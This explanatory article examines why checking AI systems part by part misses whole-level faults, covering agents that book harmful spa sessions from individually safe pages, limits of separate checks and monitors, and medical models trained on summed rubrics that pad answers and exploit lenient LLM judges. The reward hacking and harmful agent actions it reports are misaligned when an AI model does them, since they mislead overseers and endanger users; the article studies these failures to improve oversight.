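# Properties that only the whole shows, and why checking AI systems part by part misses them

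## How a whole can have a property that no part shows

Overseeing an AI system means finding out whether it behaves as the people responsible for it want. Developers do this before release, when they test a model and choose its training data. Operators do it afterwards, when they watch what the system writes. Some systems, called agents, also take actions such as clicking through websites or running programs, and operators watch those too. There is usually too much material to review at once, so overseers check it in parts. They score an answer against one criterion at a time, check a text sentence by sentence, screen training data example by example and approve actions one by one.

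Element-wise oversight means judging each part of something separately and combining the verdicts by a fixed rule, usually a sum, an average, or "flag the whole if any part fails". It takes few resources and records exactly which part failed. But it can miss whole-level properties, which are properties of a collection or sequence that nobody can read off the separate verdicts on its parts. The alternative is holistic judgement, where a person or model looks at all the parts together and gives one verdict on the whole. Holistic judgement also makes mistakes, sometimes more often than element-wise oversight, so the existence of whole-level properties doesn't by itself settle which method to use.

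Software now does much of the checking. An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, prompted to grade an output or pick the better of two. A monitor is a model or program that reads another system's activity and flags what looks harmful. The simplest monitors judge each item alone, while a stateful monitor combines evidence from earlier items with what comes later. People also use checks to decide which examples go into fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Researchers often measure a detector by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that it ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector reaches 100%.

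A spa booking makes the difficulty concrete. A colleague asks an AI assistant to book a session for Mei Lin. The session's page gives the temperature of the hot tub as 40 °C. Mei's client record mentions that she is 22 weeks pregnant, with advice to stay out of water above 38 °C. The request is ordinary, both pages are truthful and harmless, and the booking would put her at risk. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built 600 computer tasks of this shape. Writing I for the instruction and o₁ to oₙ for the screens that the agent meets, they require that

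harm(I) = false, harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, and harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.

They also tested whether their tasks met the condition. Each harmful task has a harmless twin (for Mei, a tub at 32 °C). They showed a model either one screen or all of them and asked whether it was safe to go ahead. On a scale where 0 means the model treated the twins alike, it scored 0.88 to 0.92 when it saw every screen. It averaged 0.00 when it saw only the page about the person or only the page about the item. Human annotators shown single pages flagged 2 of 144 from the harmful tasks and 3 of 144 from the harmless ones.

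An agent can see every part and still fail to judge the parts together. The agents opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of runs, but general-purpose open-weight and flagship models still took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When one sentence in the user's instruction stated the danger, they did so in 1.1% to 22.0%. Proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI stayed at or below 3.6%, though three of the five configurations did so partly because they also failed to complete harmless bookings.

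### Two coins and their exclusive-or

Logic offers a clear example of a property that only the whole shows. If we toss two fair coins and write each result as a bit, 0 or 1, the exclusive-or of the two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| First bit | Second bit | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely, so before anyone looks at the coins, the exclusive-or is equally likely to be 0 or 1, an uncertainty of exactly 1 bit. If the first coin shows 0, only the top two rows remain, and the exclusive-or is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true of the bottom two rows, which remain if the coin shows 1. Seeing the first coin alone therefore leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit, so that coin carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about the exclusive-or. The second coin alone also carries 0 bits, for the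 same reason. Seeing both coins leaves no uncertainty, so together they carry 1 − 0 = 1 bit. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats this as the standard example of synergistic information, which the whole provides but no single part does.

Suppose an exclusive-or of 1 means "bad". Any detector that reads only one coin then has an AUC of exactly 50%, because that coin shows 0 and 1 equally often in bad and good cases.

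Few real cases are this extreme. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a general way to split up what two sources X₁ and X₂ reveal about a target Y:

information from both = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source, as with two thermometers in one room. Unique information is available from only one. For the exclusive-or, these terms are all zero and the whole bit is synergistic, meaning it is available only from both sources together. If the target is instead 1 only when both coins show 1, each coin alone carries about 0.31 bits and the pair carries about 0.81, so checking the coins separately reveals some of the information but not all of it. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition infeasible for six or more variables. For large AI systems,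 it is used more often as a vocabulary than as a way to measure.

So far the trouble lies in how little each part reveals. A further one lies in how the verdicts combine. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, proved that no weighted sum of separate checks computes the exclusive-or. Let a checker add a points if the first bit is 1 and b points if the second is 1, and flag the pair when the total exceeds a threshold t. To get all four rows right it needs

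- 0 ≤ t (neither bit is 1, no flag),
- a > t (only the first is 1, flag),
- b > t (only the second is 1, flag),
- a + b ≤ t (both are 1, no flag).

The two middle lines give a + b > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last line. Minsky and Papert write out the proof for the opposite target, "the bits match". They also consider parity, which is whether the number of 1s among many bits is odd. A weighted sum of checks can compute parity only if at least one check covers every bit.

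This matters outside logic because matching problems have the same structure. Suppose the spa has a second client, Tom, who is allergic to almonds, and offers a massage that uses almond oil. Mei in the hot tub is dangerous, and so is Tom on the massage table, but both are fine if they swap. Now suppose we give every client and every treatment a risk score and flag a booking when the sum passes a threshold. Both dangerous bookings must score above the threshold and both safe ones at or below it, so the dangerous pair must have a higher combined total than the safe pair. But the two pairs contain the same clients and treatments, so their combined totals are equal and no choice of scores can work.

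### What a single run cannot reveal

Computer security has a theory of this problem. Each run of a program leaves a trace, the sequence of states that the program went through. Some requirements hold for a program exactly when they hold for each of its traces individually. One example is "no writing to the network after reading a file", which a program violates exactly when at least one of its runs does. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a requirement a trace property. They define it as a set of permitted traces, and a program satisfies it if all the program's traces are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of traces, so it can express requirements on how runs relate to each other, which a trace property cannot.

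The leading example is the requirement that secrets must not affect public output. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule determining which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the program meets the requirement. A second program always outputs the secret bit, so it violates the requirement. Yet every run of the leaky program is also a run that the safe program could have produced. A monitor that reads one run therefore has no grounds for treating the two programs differently, and neither does a monitor that reads a million runs one at a time but keeps no record of earlier ones. A more intelligent monitor would have the same problem, because no single run contains the evidence.

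Their other main example is the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be at most one second. Whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were. No finite log can prove a violation, because enough quick responses later could bring the mean back down. Capping the response time of every run instead would let a monitor check runs one at a time, but the cap is stricter and rejects programs that meet the average requirement. Overseers frequently make this substitution, often without noticing that they have changed the requirement.

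The remedy, where one exists, is to compare runs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if every violation shows up in some group of at most k runs, the requirement is equivalent to an ordinary safety rule on k copies of the program running side by side. For example, suppose a system stores a secret in k shares, all of which are needed to reveal it. Each run may output one share without harm, but the secret leaks if the runs together output all k. Checking single runs misses this leak, but finding it is routine when runs are checked k at a time. If the number of shares has no limit, no fixed k is enough.

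Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes a basic algorithm for a monitor of this kind. The monitor stores the runs so far and tracks how close every combination of them has come to a violation. When a new run starts, the monitor opens a new entry for each combination that includes it. Even a rule about pairs gives roughly half a million combinations after a thousand runs. Better data structures reduce the work, but the monitor must still keep some memory of earlier runs or of the constraints they impose. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) deals with some requirements on which an outside observer can never reach a definite verdict, however much it stores. These requirements become checkable once the monitor also has information about which runs the system can produce.

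### Four ways to belong to the whole

The examples so far differ in what an overseer would need in order to catch the fault. It helps to sort them.

*Combination.* Bleach and ammonia-based cleaners are each reasonable for cleaning a bathroom, but mixing them produces a toxic gas. Mei's booking is a fault of this kind, and the checker needs to see the parts together to find it.

A property can depend on the order of the parts. An electrician who cuts the power before touching a wire is safe, but one who touches the wire first may not be. Both take the same actions, so checking each action separately, or summing over all of them, gives the same result for both. The rule about files and networks also depends on order, and a single run is enough to check it, provided that the checker reads the run as a sequence and doesn't approve its steps one at a time. Whether a property belongs to the whole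 therefore depends on what counts as a part.

Parts that are each safe alone can add up past a safe limit. No single passenger overloads a lift, but the fifteenth to step in may make it unsafe. The right check adds up the passengers' weights. A rule that flags the lift only if one passenger is too heavy would miss the overload, as would a monitor that resets to zero with each new passenger.

Some properties show only in a *pattern across cases*. If a landlord turns down every applicant with a foreign surname over five years, and hardly anyone else, that is strong evidence of discrimination, even though a single rejection is no evidence of it. The checker has to compare cases, usually against some idea of what an innocent record would look like. Other examples are leaks of secrets across runs and click fraud, in which each click on an advertisement can pass for an ordinary visitor's.

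Real failures often mix these. A series of small requests can matter because of its total and its order at once.

### When checking the parts is enough

Element-wise oversight works when some single part always gives a violation away. If a company bans credit card numbers from its public documents, a program can search each page separately, and a document is clean when every page is. (Split a number across a page break and the search fails, so the parts have to be large enough to hold the fault.)

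It can be hard to determine how large the parts must be for a check to work, and the answer varies between properties. In *Perceptrons*, a book about simple machines that decide by adding up weighted evidence, Minsky and Papert (1969) compare convex figures with connected ones. A figure fails to be convex exactly when there are three points on a line with the outer two inside the figure and the middle one outside. Checking every triplet and rejecting the figure if any triplet fails is therefore a complete test. No such test exists for connectedness, whether the figure is all in one piece, at any fixed size of check. Suppose each check covers at most k points, and two long bars are separated by a narrow gap more than k squares long, where filling any one square joins the bars. A correct test needs some check that rejects the separate bars, but that check ignores at least one square of the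 gap. If that square is filled, the figure becomes connected and the check still rejects it.

Checking a system part by part also works when the property being checked is a sum of the parts' contributions, which happens less often than one would think. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions for this. The property must stay the same when parts trade places or when similar parts replace them. It must change only in amount when parts are added or removed. It must stay the same when the system is taken apart and its parts are regrouped. And the parts must neither help nor hinder one another in producing it. Mass meets all four conditions, but the critical mass of a fissile material does not, since lumps that are safe apart can start a chain reaction together. Even volume fails, because salt and water take up less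 room as a solution than they did separately.

Wimsatt warns that properties tend to look additive because nobody has varied the conditions that would show otherwise. Amplifiers connected in a row multiply a signal by the same total factor in any order (this counts as additive because multiplication becomes addition on the decibel scale). But order matters when the same amplifiers are wired partly in parallel, and it matters even in a row when real amplifiers operate beyond their working range. A grading rubric that adds up points for separate criteria also relies on additivity, which may hold for the answers its designers had seen and fail for others.

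Philosophers discuss wholes of this sort as cases of emergence, and some make much stronger claims than oversight needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* distinguishes strong emergence, in which wholes have fundamentally new causal powers that their physical basis lacks, from weak emergence, which is compatible with everything being physically determined. A property can belong to the whole without strong emergence, simply because it depends on how the parts fit together. Wimsatt's example is an electronic oscillator. A coil, a capacitor and a resistor don't oscillate alone, but they do when connected in the right way to a voltage source, and textbook theory predicts the frequency from the parts. Riedl and Rosas apply a similarly modest standard to claims about AI, under which behaviour counts as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about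 the outcome.

### A missing check or an impossible one

When a system passes all its checks and still fails, the first explanation to consider is that a separate check would have caught the fault, but nobody wrote it. The remedy is then to add that check, and talking about wholes and parts adds nothing. The other explanation is that no list of separate checks could have caught the fault. Any investigation of such a failure should establish which explanation is correct.

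A fairly clean way to show that separate checks could not have worked is to find a good whole and a bad whole whose parts get the same verdicts. The electrician's two sequences are such a pair, and so are the leaky program and the safe one when their runs coincide. For rules that add up points, the swapped spa bookings are such a pair. If a check was merely missing, one can show that by writing it.

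Both demonstrations depend on what counts as a check. Minsky and Papert point out that without restrictions, any computation qualifies as a set of separate checks, because one of the "checks" can be the entire computation. A rubric with the line "the answer is good overall" does this, since that line is a judgement of the whole answer. The rule for combining the checks needs the same scrutiny. Two checkers who each report one coin are enough to find the exclusive-or if someone compares their reports instead of adding them, but then the oversight happens in the comparison.

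A check must also avoid false alarms. A spa could protect Mei by checking a single page and refusing the 40 °C tub to everyone. That rule would correctly distinguish her harmful booking from the matching harmless one at 32 °C, but it would also turn away every client who could have used the tub safely. A separate check counts as the missing one only if it catches the bad wholes and lets the good ones through.

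After almost any failure, somebody can write the rule that would have stopped it, so missing checks look more common in hindsight than they are. For Mei the rule is "no pregnant clients in water above 38 °C", and it already needs two pages. The next failure will involve a different client and a different treatment. A hundred relevant facts about people and a hundred about treatments make ten thousand pairs, and a list that covers each one is possible in principle but impractical.

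## Medical answers that score higher and get worse

In one test of a medical chatbot, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The chatbot replies with 10,890 characters, about four pages. Physicians had written two criteria for the reply. First, it should recommend care with enough urgency but without alarm, and the emergency referral "should not be overly verbose, unclear, or indirect". Second, it should seek the missing facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care, or give advice for each likely situation. According to an LLM judge, the reply met neither criterion.

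Researchers had trained this chatbot to satisfy long lists of medical criteria, and it did get better at satisfying them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which reports the case, traces much of the failure to how the training added up the criteria. In the spa example, the verdicts on the parts only decided whether a booking went ahead. Here they also determine what the model learns to write, so a flaw in how they are combined can grow with every round of training.

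### How a rubric becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers a question several times, a program scores the answers, and the training makes the better-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Medical advice has no answer key, so developers use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria against which a judge scores a response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a procedure that later studies build on:

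1. A strong language model reads a reference answer to each practice question and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question. A criterion weighs 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 if it names a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. An LLM judge decides, for every answer and every criterion, whether the answer meets the criterion.
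4. A formula combines the verdicts on each answer into one number, the reward.
5. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the 16 and adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more likely.

The usual formula is a weighted sum. Let the weights be w₁ to wₘ, and let sᵢ be 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. Then

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ).

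This is additive aggregation, which combines the verdicts on each criterion into a score so that one criterion can make up for another. Some rubrics also give negative weights to faults, and then only the positive weights go in the denominator. The method appeals to developers because they can see exactly where an answer lost points.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. That version did best overall. They warned that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle", but most later work kept using them.

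### Coverage rises and appropriateness falls

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the sum with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The researchers trained it for 300 steps on medical questions whose rubrics typically hold 20 to 30 criteria, and repeated the training three times. They then evaluated it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

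They scored the answers in two ways. Rubric coverage measures how well an answer meets HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which are much like the lists used in training. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. It uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training.

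Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on a scale of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who tracked only coverage would have seen steady progress and missed the decline in appropriateness. On Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat that saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50.

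Both scores come from an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not doctors. On a scale from 0 to 1, its agreement with physicians on these criteria was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On complex responses, the figures were 0.45 and 0.57. A second judge from a different model family, GPT-5.6-luna, also found the fall. It marked all the answers more harshly, but still gave the untrained model 33.7 and the trained model 14.4.

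The researchers also tested the models without rubrics. They showed each judge a question with two anonymous answers, one from the untrained model and one from the trained model, and asked which was better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 65.7% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%.

Length is an obvious possible cause, because the trained model's answers averaged 11,700 characters and the untrained model's 3,000. When the researchers halved the maximum length during training, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely changed, reaching 27.1. Shortening the answers didn't undo the damage, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show how much length itself matters.

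They also tried a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour during training. Appropriateness stayed at 25.8 and 27.9 at two weaker settings. It recovered to 49.3 at the strongest, but mostly because the penalty prevented the model from learning, and coverage was only 1.8 points above the untrained model's.

Rubric training can also reduce a model's medical knowledge. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the Korean company NAVER, cites an earlier project that trained Qwen3-32B on rubrics. The model's score on a hard subset of HealthBench rose from 9.46 to 33.17, but its score on a multiple-choice medical test fell from 22.41 to 17.55. The KMed team avoided such a loss by training a separate specialist model for each kind of task and then combining them into one.

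### Lenient judges and incomplete lists

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) reported a similar reversal a few months earlier in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The researchers distinguish hacking that relies on a judge's mistakes from hacking that would succeed even with a perfect judge because the rubric leaves something out.

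To measure the judge's mistakes, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with one LLM judge. Three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had credited since the last check but not at that check. The exploitation rate is the share of those new credits, by weight, that all three reference models reject:

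exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three reject) / (weight of all new credits).

With GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the apparent new progress was false. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

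Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds of mistake. In 36.0% of them, a criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a matching topic in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

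Training with the strong judge did not remove the reversal. In medicine, the three reference models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they still had five broad headings to rate, including conciseness and factual correctness. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

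Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the worse answers to missing criteria. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than every way an answer can be bloated, misleading or beside the point. Of the 12,956 criteria they classified, those rewarding the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those rewarding correctness or the absence of a fault carried only 8.6%. Over the training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

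HealthBench's criteria are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on correctness and absence. On 33% of the HealthBench prompts that both methods could decide, rubric-based judging favoured the trained model while rubric-free judging favoured the original. The figure was 70% on the less balanced rubrics. This fits the explanation, though Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational and that they ran each training set-up only once.

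If they are right, this is a case of the missing check, and the remedy is to write better lists. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) takes the same view in its mathematics, modeling the true quality of an answer as a function of hidden criteria, and argues that developers should identify all of them.

Even when a rubric includes a criterion, a model can get worse on it as its total score rises. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on everyday chat and tracked different parts of the rubric separately. The total kept rising while the score on conciseness criteria steadily fell. Those criteria made up a third of the weight for communication style, but style counted for much less of the total than the qualities that were improving, so the model gained more points by listing extra material than it lost by being wordy.

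### Why a sum favours the cheapest criteria

Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby has five criteria, each worth one point. A short answer gets the urgent matter right but leaves out home care. A long answer covers almost everything but never mentions the baby's age, which matters because a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent medical attention.

| Criterion | Short answer | Long answer |
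|---|---|---|
| Asks the baby's age, or says that a fever under three months is urgent | met | missed |
| Lists warning signs | met | met |
| Says whom to call | met | met |
| Suggests fluids | missed | met |
| Suggests light clothing | missed | met |
| **Score by sum** | 3/5 = 0.6 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| **Score by groups** | 3/5 = 0.6 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

The last row uses conjunctive grouping, which gives credit for a group of criteria only when an answer meets all of them. The first three criteria form a group worth three points, and the two about home care form a group worth two. The long answer gets none of the first group's three points because it misses one criterion, so the ranking reverses.

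Training doesn't just rank two finished answers, so we also need to know which changes to the model earn the most. Let pᵢ be the chance that an answer meets criterion i, and W the total weight. Under the sum, the expected reward is (w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ)/W. Raising pᵢ by a small amount d therefore adds

d × wᵢ/W,

whatever the model does about the other criteria. In the example, a rise of 0.1 adds 0.02 for any of the five.

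But the criteria aren't equally easy to learn. Suppose half of the model's answers already mention fluids and one in fifty brings up the baby's age. If the model writes eight answers at a time, 99% of the time some will mention fluids and some won't, which gives the algorithm a difference to reinforce. At least one of the eight brings up the baby's age only about 15% of the time. So training reinforces mentioning fluids far more often, even though both criteria earn the same reward.

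Grouping changes what each improvement is worth. If the criteria succeed or fail independently, raising pᵢ by d now adds

d × (weight of the group/W) × (the chances of all other criteria in the group, multiplied together).

Suppose warning signs and whom to call each appear in half of the answers. Asking the age, the hardest criterion in the group, is now the most valuable. Raising the chance of asking it by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 3/5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.015. Doing the same for whom to call adds only 0.1 × 3/5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0006, because an answer that says whom to call but doesn't ask the age still fails the group.

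In the home care group, though, if half of the answers mention light clothing, raising the share that mention fluids by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 2/5 × 0.5 = 0.02 to the score, the same as under the sum. Grouping stops criteria within a group from making up for one another, but a high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checked this incentive before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the 100-point reward changed. A harmless rewording moved it by about one point. Under the sum, naming one more item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, and recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need changed it by 0.3. An answer could therefore score higher after dropping its most important advice and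 adding a medical term.

When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the score. But deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8, less than the theory suggests. This is probably because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group containing that advice, so deleting it couldn't lower their score for that group any further.

### Separating the two explanations

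The researchers then trained models with many versions of the reward. The version labeled "groups, original wording" in the table keeps every criterion word for word and changes only how the criteria combine.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
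| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Sum, plus one criterion on fit | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten groups, plus the criterion on fit | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria but keeping their original wording gives the cleanest evidence that aggregation matters. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost with the sum, about a third, without adding any criteria. The worst of its three training runs scored 31.9, higher than the best run with the sum, which scored 28.4.

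Scoring the whole list at once recovers nearly 40% of the loss, but it is weaker evidence in this dispute. A judge who gives one overall score can mark an answer down for faults that nobody listed. That seems to have happened in the editing test, where the needless risky test lowered the overall score by 4.5 points although no criterion forbade it. The overall score therefore changes the aggregation and also fills some of the gaps in the rubric.

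The best evidence for Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation comes from the criterion on fit, which requires an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it to the ordinary sum recovers 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping does. The researchers don't count it as part of their method, because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. But it tests Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation directly, and the result supports it. Combining the criterion with rewritten groups recovers 61% of the loss, more than either does alone.

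So both explanations are partly right. The later study goes a little too far when it says the criteria aren't part of the problem, and the earlier one can't explain why regrouping the same words led to an improvement.

The case also differs from the exclusive-or, where no weights could work. In the baby example, a sum would rank the short answer first if the age criterion weighed more than the fluids and clothing criteria together. But with thirty criteria, a critical one has to outweigh all the others that an answer could meet instead. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, which were about 13.5% of the total, and appropriateness didn't improve. A much heavier weighting might have done better, because if all weights had started equal, the critical criteria would still have held less than half of the points after tripling.

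Criteria with equal weights can also have unequal influence on the total score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens because a judge giving graded scores separates good from bad answers more sharply on some criteria than on others. Evening out that influence made the rankings worse in most of their tests. In one, the share of answer sets in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

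A missing criterion can itself be about the whole answer. A judge has to read the entire answer to decide whether it buries its emergency referral, because each of the surrounding sentences may be accurate and useful. The criterion on fit requires this kind of reading, so adding it to the list brings a small holistic judgement into a system of separate checks.

How verdicts are combined into a score seems to matter much less when nobody trains a model on that score. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only how they were combined, and found no consistent improvement in how well the rubrics evaluated answers. This is compatible with the medical findings, because ordinary answers don't come from a model trained for hundreds of steps to raise the summed score.

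### How well the remedies work

The rewritten groups in the table come from ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, then rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

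One practice question comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria are sorted into four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, the expected examinations and clear communication. An answer fails the emergency group if, for example, it presents the situation as non-urgent.

On the fever message, the model trained this way wrote 5,277 characters and met both of the physicians' criteria. Across all medical questions its appropriateness was 36.8, above the sum's 26.0 but well below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model's cautious answers left out much of what the detailed criteria required, so it isn't an ideal to return to. Still, judges comparing the two models without a rubric disagreed on whether ProRubric had improved anything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model in about two thirds of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose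 the untrained one in 80%.

As the example predicts, the shortfall arises because the group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the reward. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters. In the car accident rubric, the emergency group carries 59 of 233 points, so an answer that misses the emergency completely can still get about three quarters of the reward.

Putting all the criteria into one group removes that loophole, but in around two thirds of cases all eight answers to a question then got identical rewards, which gave the algorithm nothing to learn from. Appropriateness was about the same, at 36.9. All-or-nothing credit doesn't seem to be essential, since giving partial credit for each group produced 36.3. The improvement came from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

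Grouping also makes the judge's task harder. Mahmoud and colleagues found that LLM judges' most common mistake is accepting an answer that meets only part of a compound criterion. A conjunctive group is a large compound criterion, so a lenient judge could undo much of the benefit of grouping.

Another approach keeps the summed score and tries to find the missing criteria in advance. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one language model write a deliberately bad answer that satisfies every criterion in a rubric. For example, if a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. If a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

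The method, RubricArmor, raised the rubrics' accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 70.1% to 77.1%. The average number of criteria barely grew, so most of the gain came from better criteria, not longer lists. Models trained on the revised rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, but none of the 15 was medical.

However, RubricArmor looks only for bad answers that get full marks. The long answer about the baby scored 4 out of 5, so it wouldn't count as a successful attack, even though it beat a better answer. The method is meant to find missing criteria, and it doesn't address the separate problem of a high score on one criterion making up for a low score on another.

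Xia and colleagues address both. To stop heavily weighted qualities from crowding out the rest, they compare answers to the same question on one quality at a time, put the results on a common scale and average them with equal weight. On Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, this raised the average score late in training from 67.4 to 72.5. The final answers were 13% shorter than with the ordinary sum, and conciseness suffered less. On HealthBench the gain was smaller, from 53.8 to 55.7, perhaps because the medical rubrics were already more evenly balanced.

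To recover qualities that the rubric lacks, Xia and colleagues use a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer overall. Much of its score reflects qualities already in the rubric, so they keep only the part that the rubric scores can't predict and add it as an extra quality. The combination scored 79.6 on Arena-Hard, but the overall preference score alone reached 77.1, nearly ten points more than the rubric alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from judging answers as a whole, and only a little from the way the two scores were combined. Arena-Hard also compares whole answers, which may favour a model trained on overall preferences. They tested the method only on chat because they had no ready-made preference model for medicine.

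The best medical result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came from fine-tuning the model, without reinforcement learning, on example answers supplied with the training dataset. Each answer was the best of six according to its rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model, and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Picking the best of a few answers by rubric score evidently did no harm here, while hundreds of steps of training towards a similar score did. But fine-tuning lowered scores on other tests, by 5.7 points on a medical exam for the 4B model and by 12.0 on a test of graduate-level science for the 8B model.

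### Where the effect is weak or absent

The researchers repeated the weighted-sum training in three other domains. There they measured appropriateness by four general criteria: whether the answer addresses the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids needless material, and separates what is known from what is uncertain. The last two columns give the share of decided pairs in which a judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

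| Domain | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The sum worked for writing, where appropriateness rose and both judges almost always preferred the trained model. In dialogue, appropriateness fell somewhat, mostly because of needless material, but both judges still favoured the trained model overall. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how much one minds the needless material.

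The science results are harder to interpret because the two judges reached opposite verdicts on the same answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna favored the untrained model. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro separately about needless material, it passed at most 1% of the trained model's answers in those comparisons, against 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. It identified the padding but still judged the fuller answers better.

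Rubric requirements explain part of the difference between domains. Many medical criteria only require an answer to mention something. Naming an item without discussing it earned 32% as much reward as adding real content in medicine, 13% as much in dialogue, and no detectable reward in writing or science. Science criteria often require a derivation, which a model can't fake by mentioning a term, and 195 of 300 attempts to do so left the reward unchanged. Regrouping the original criteria also helped less in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups.

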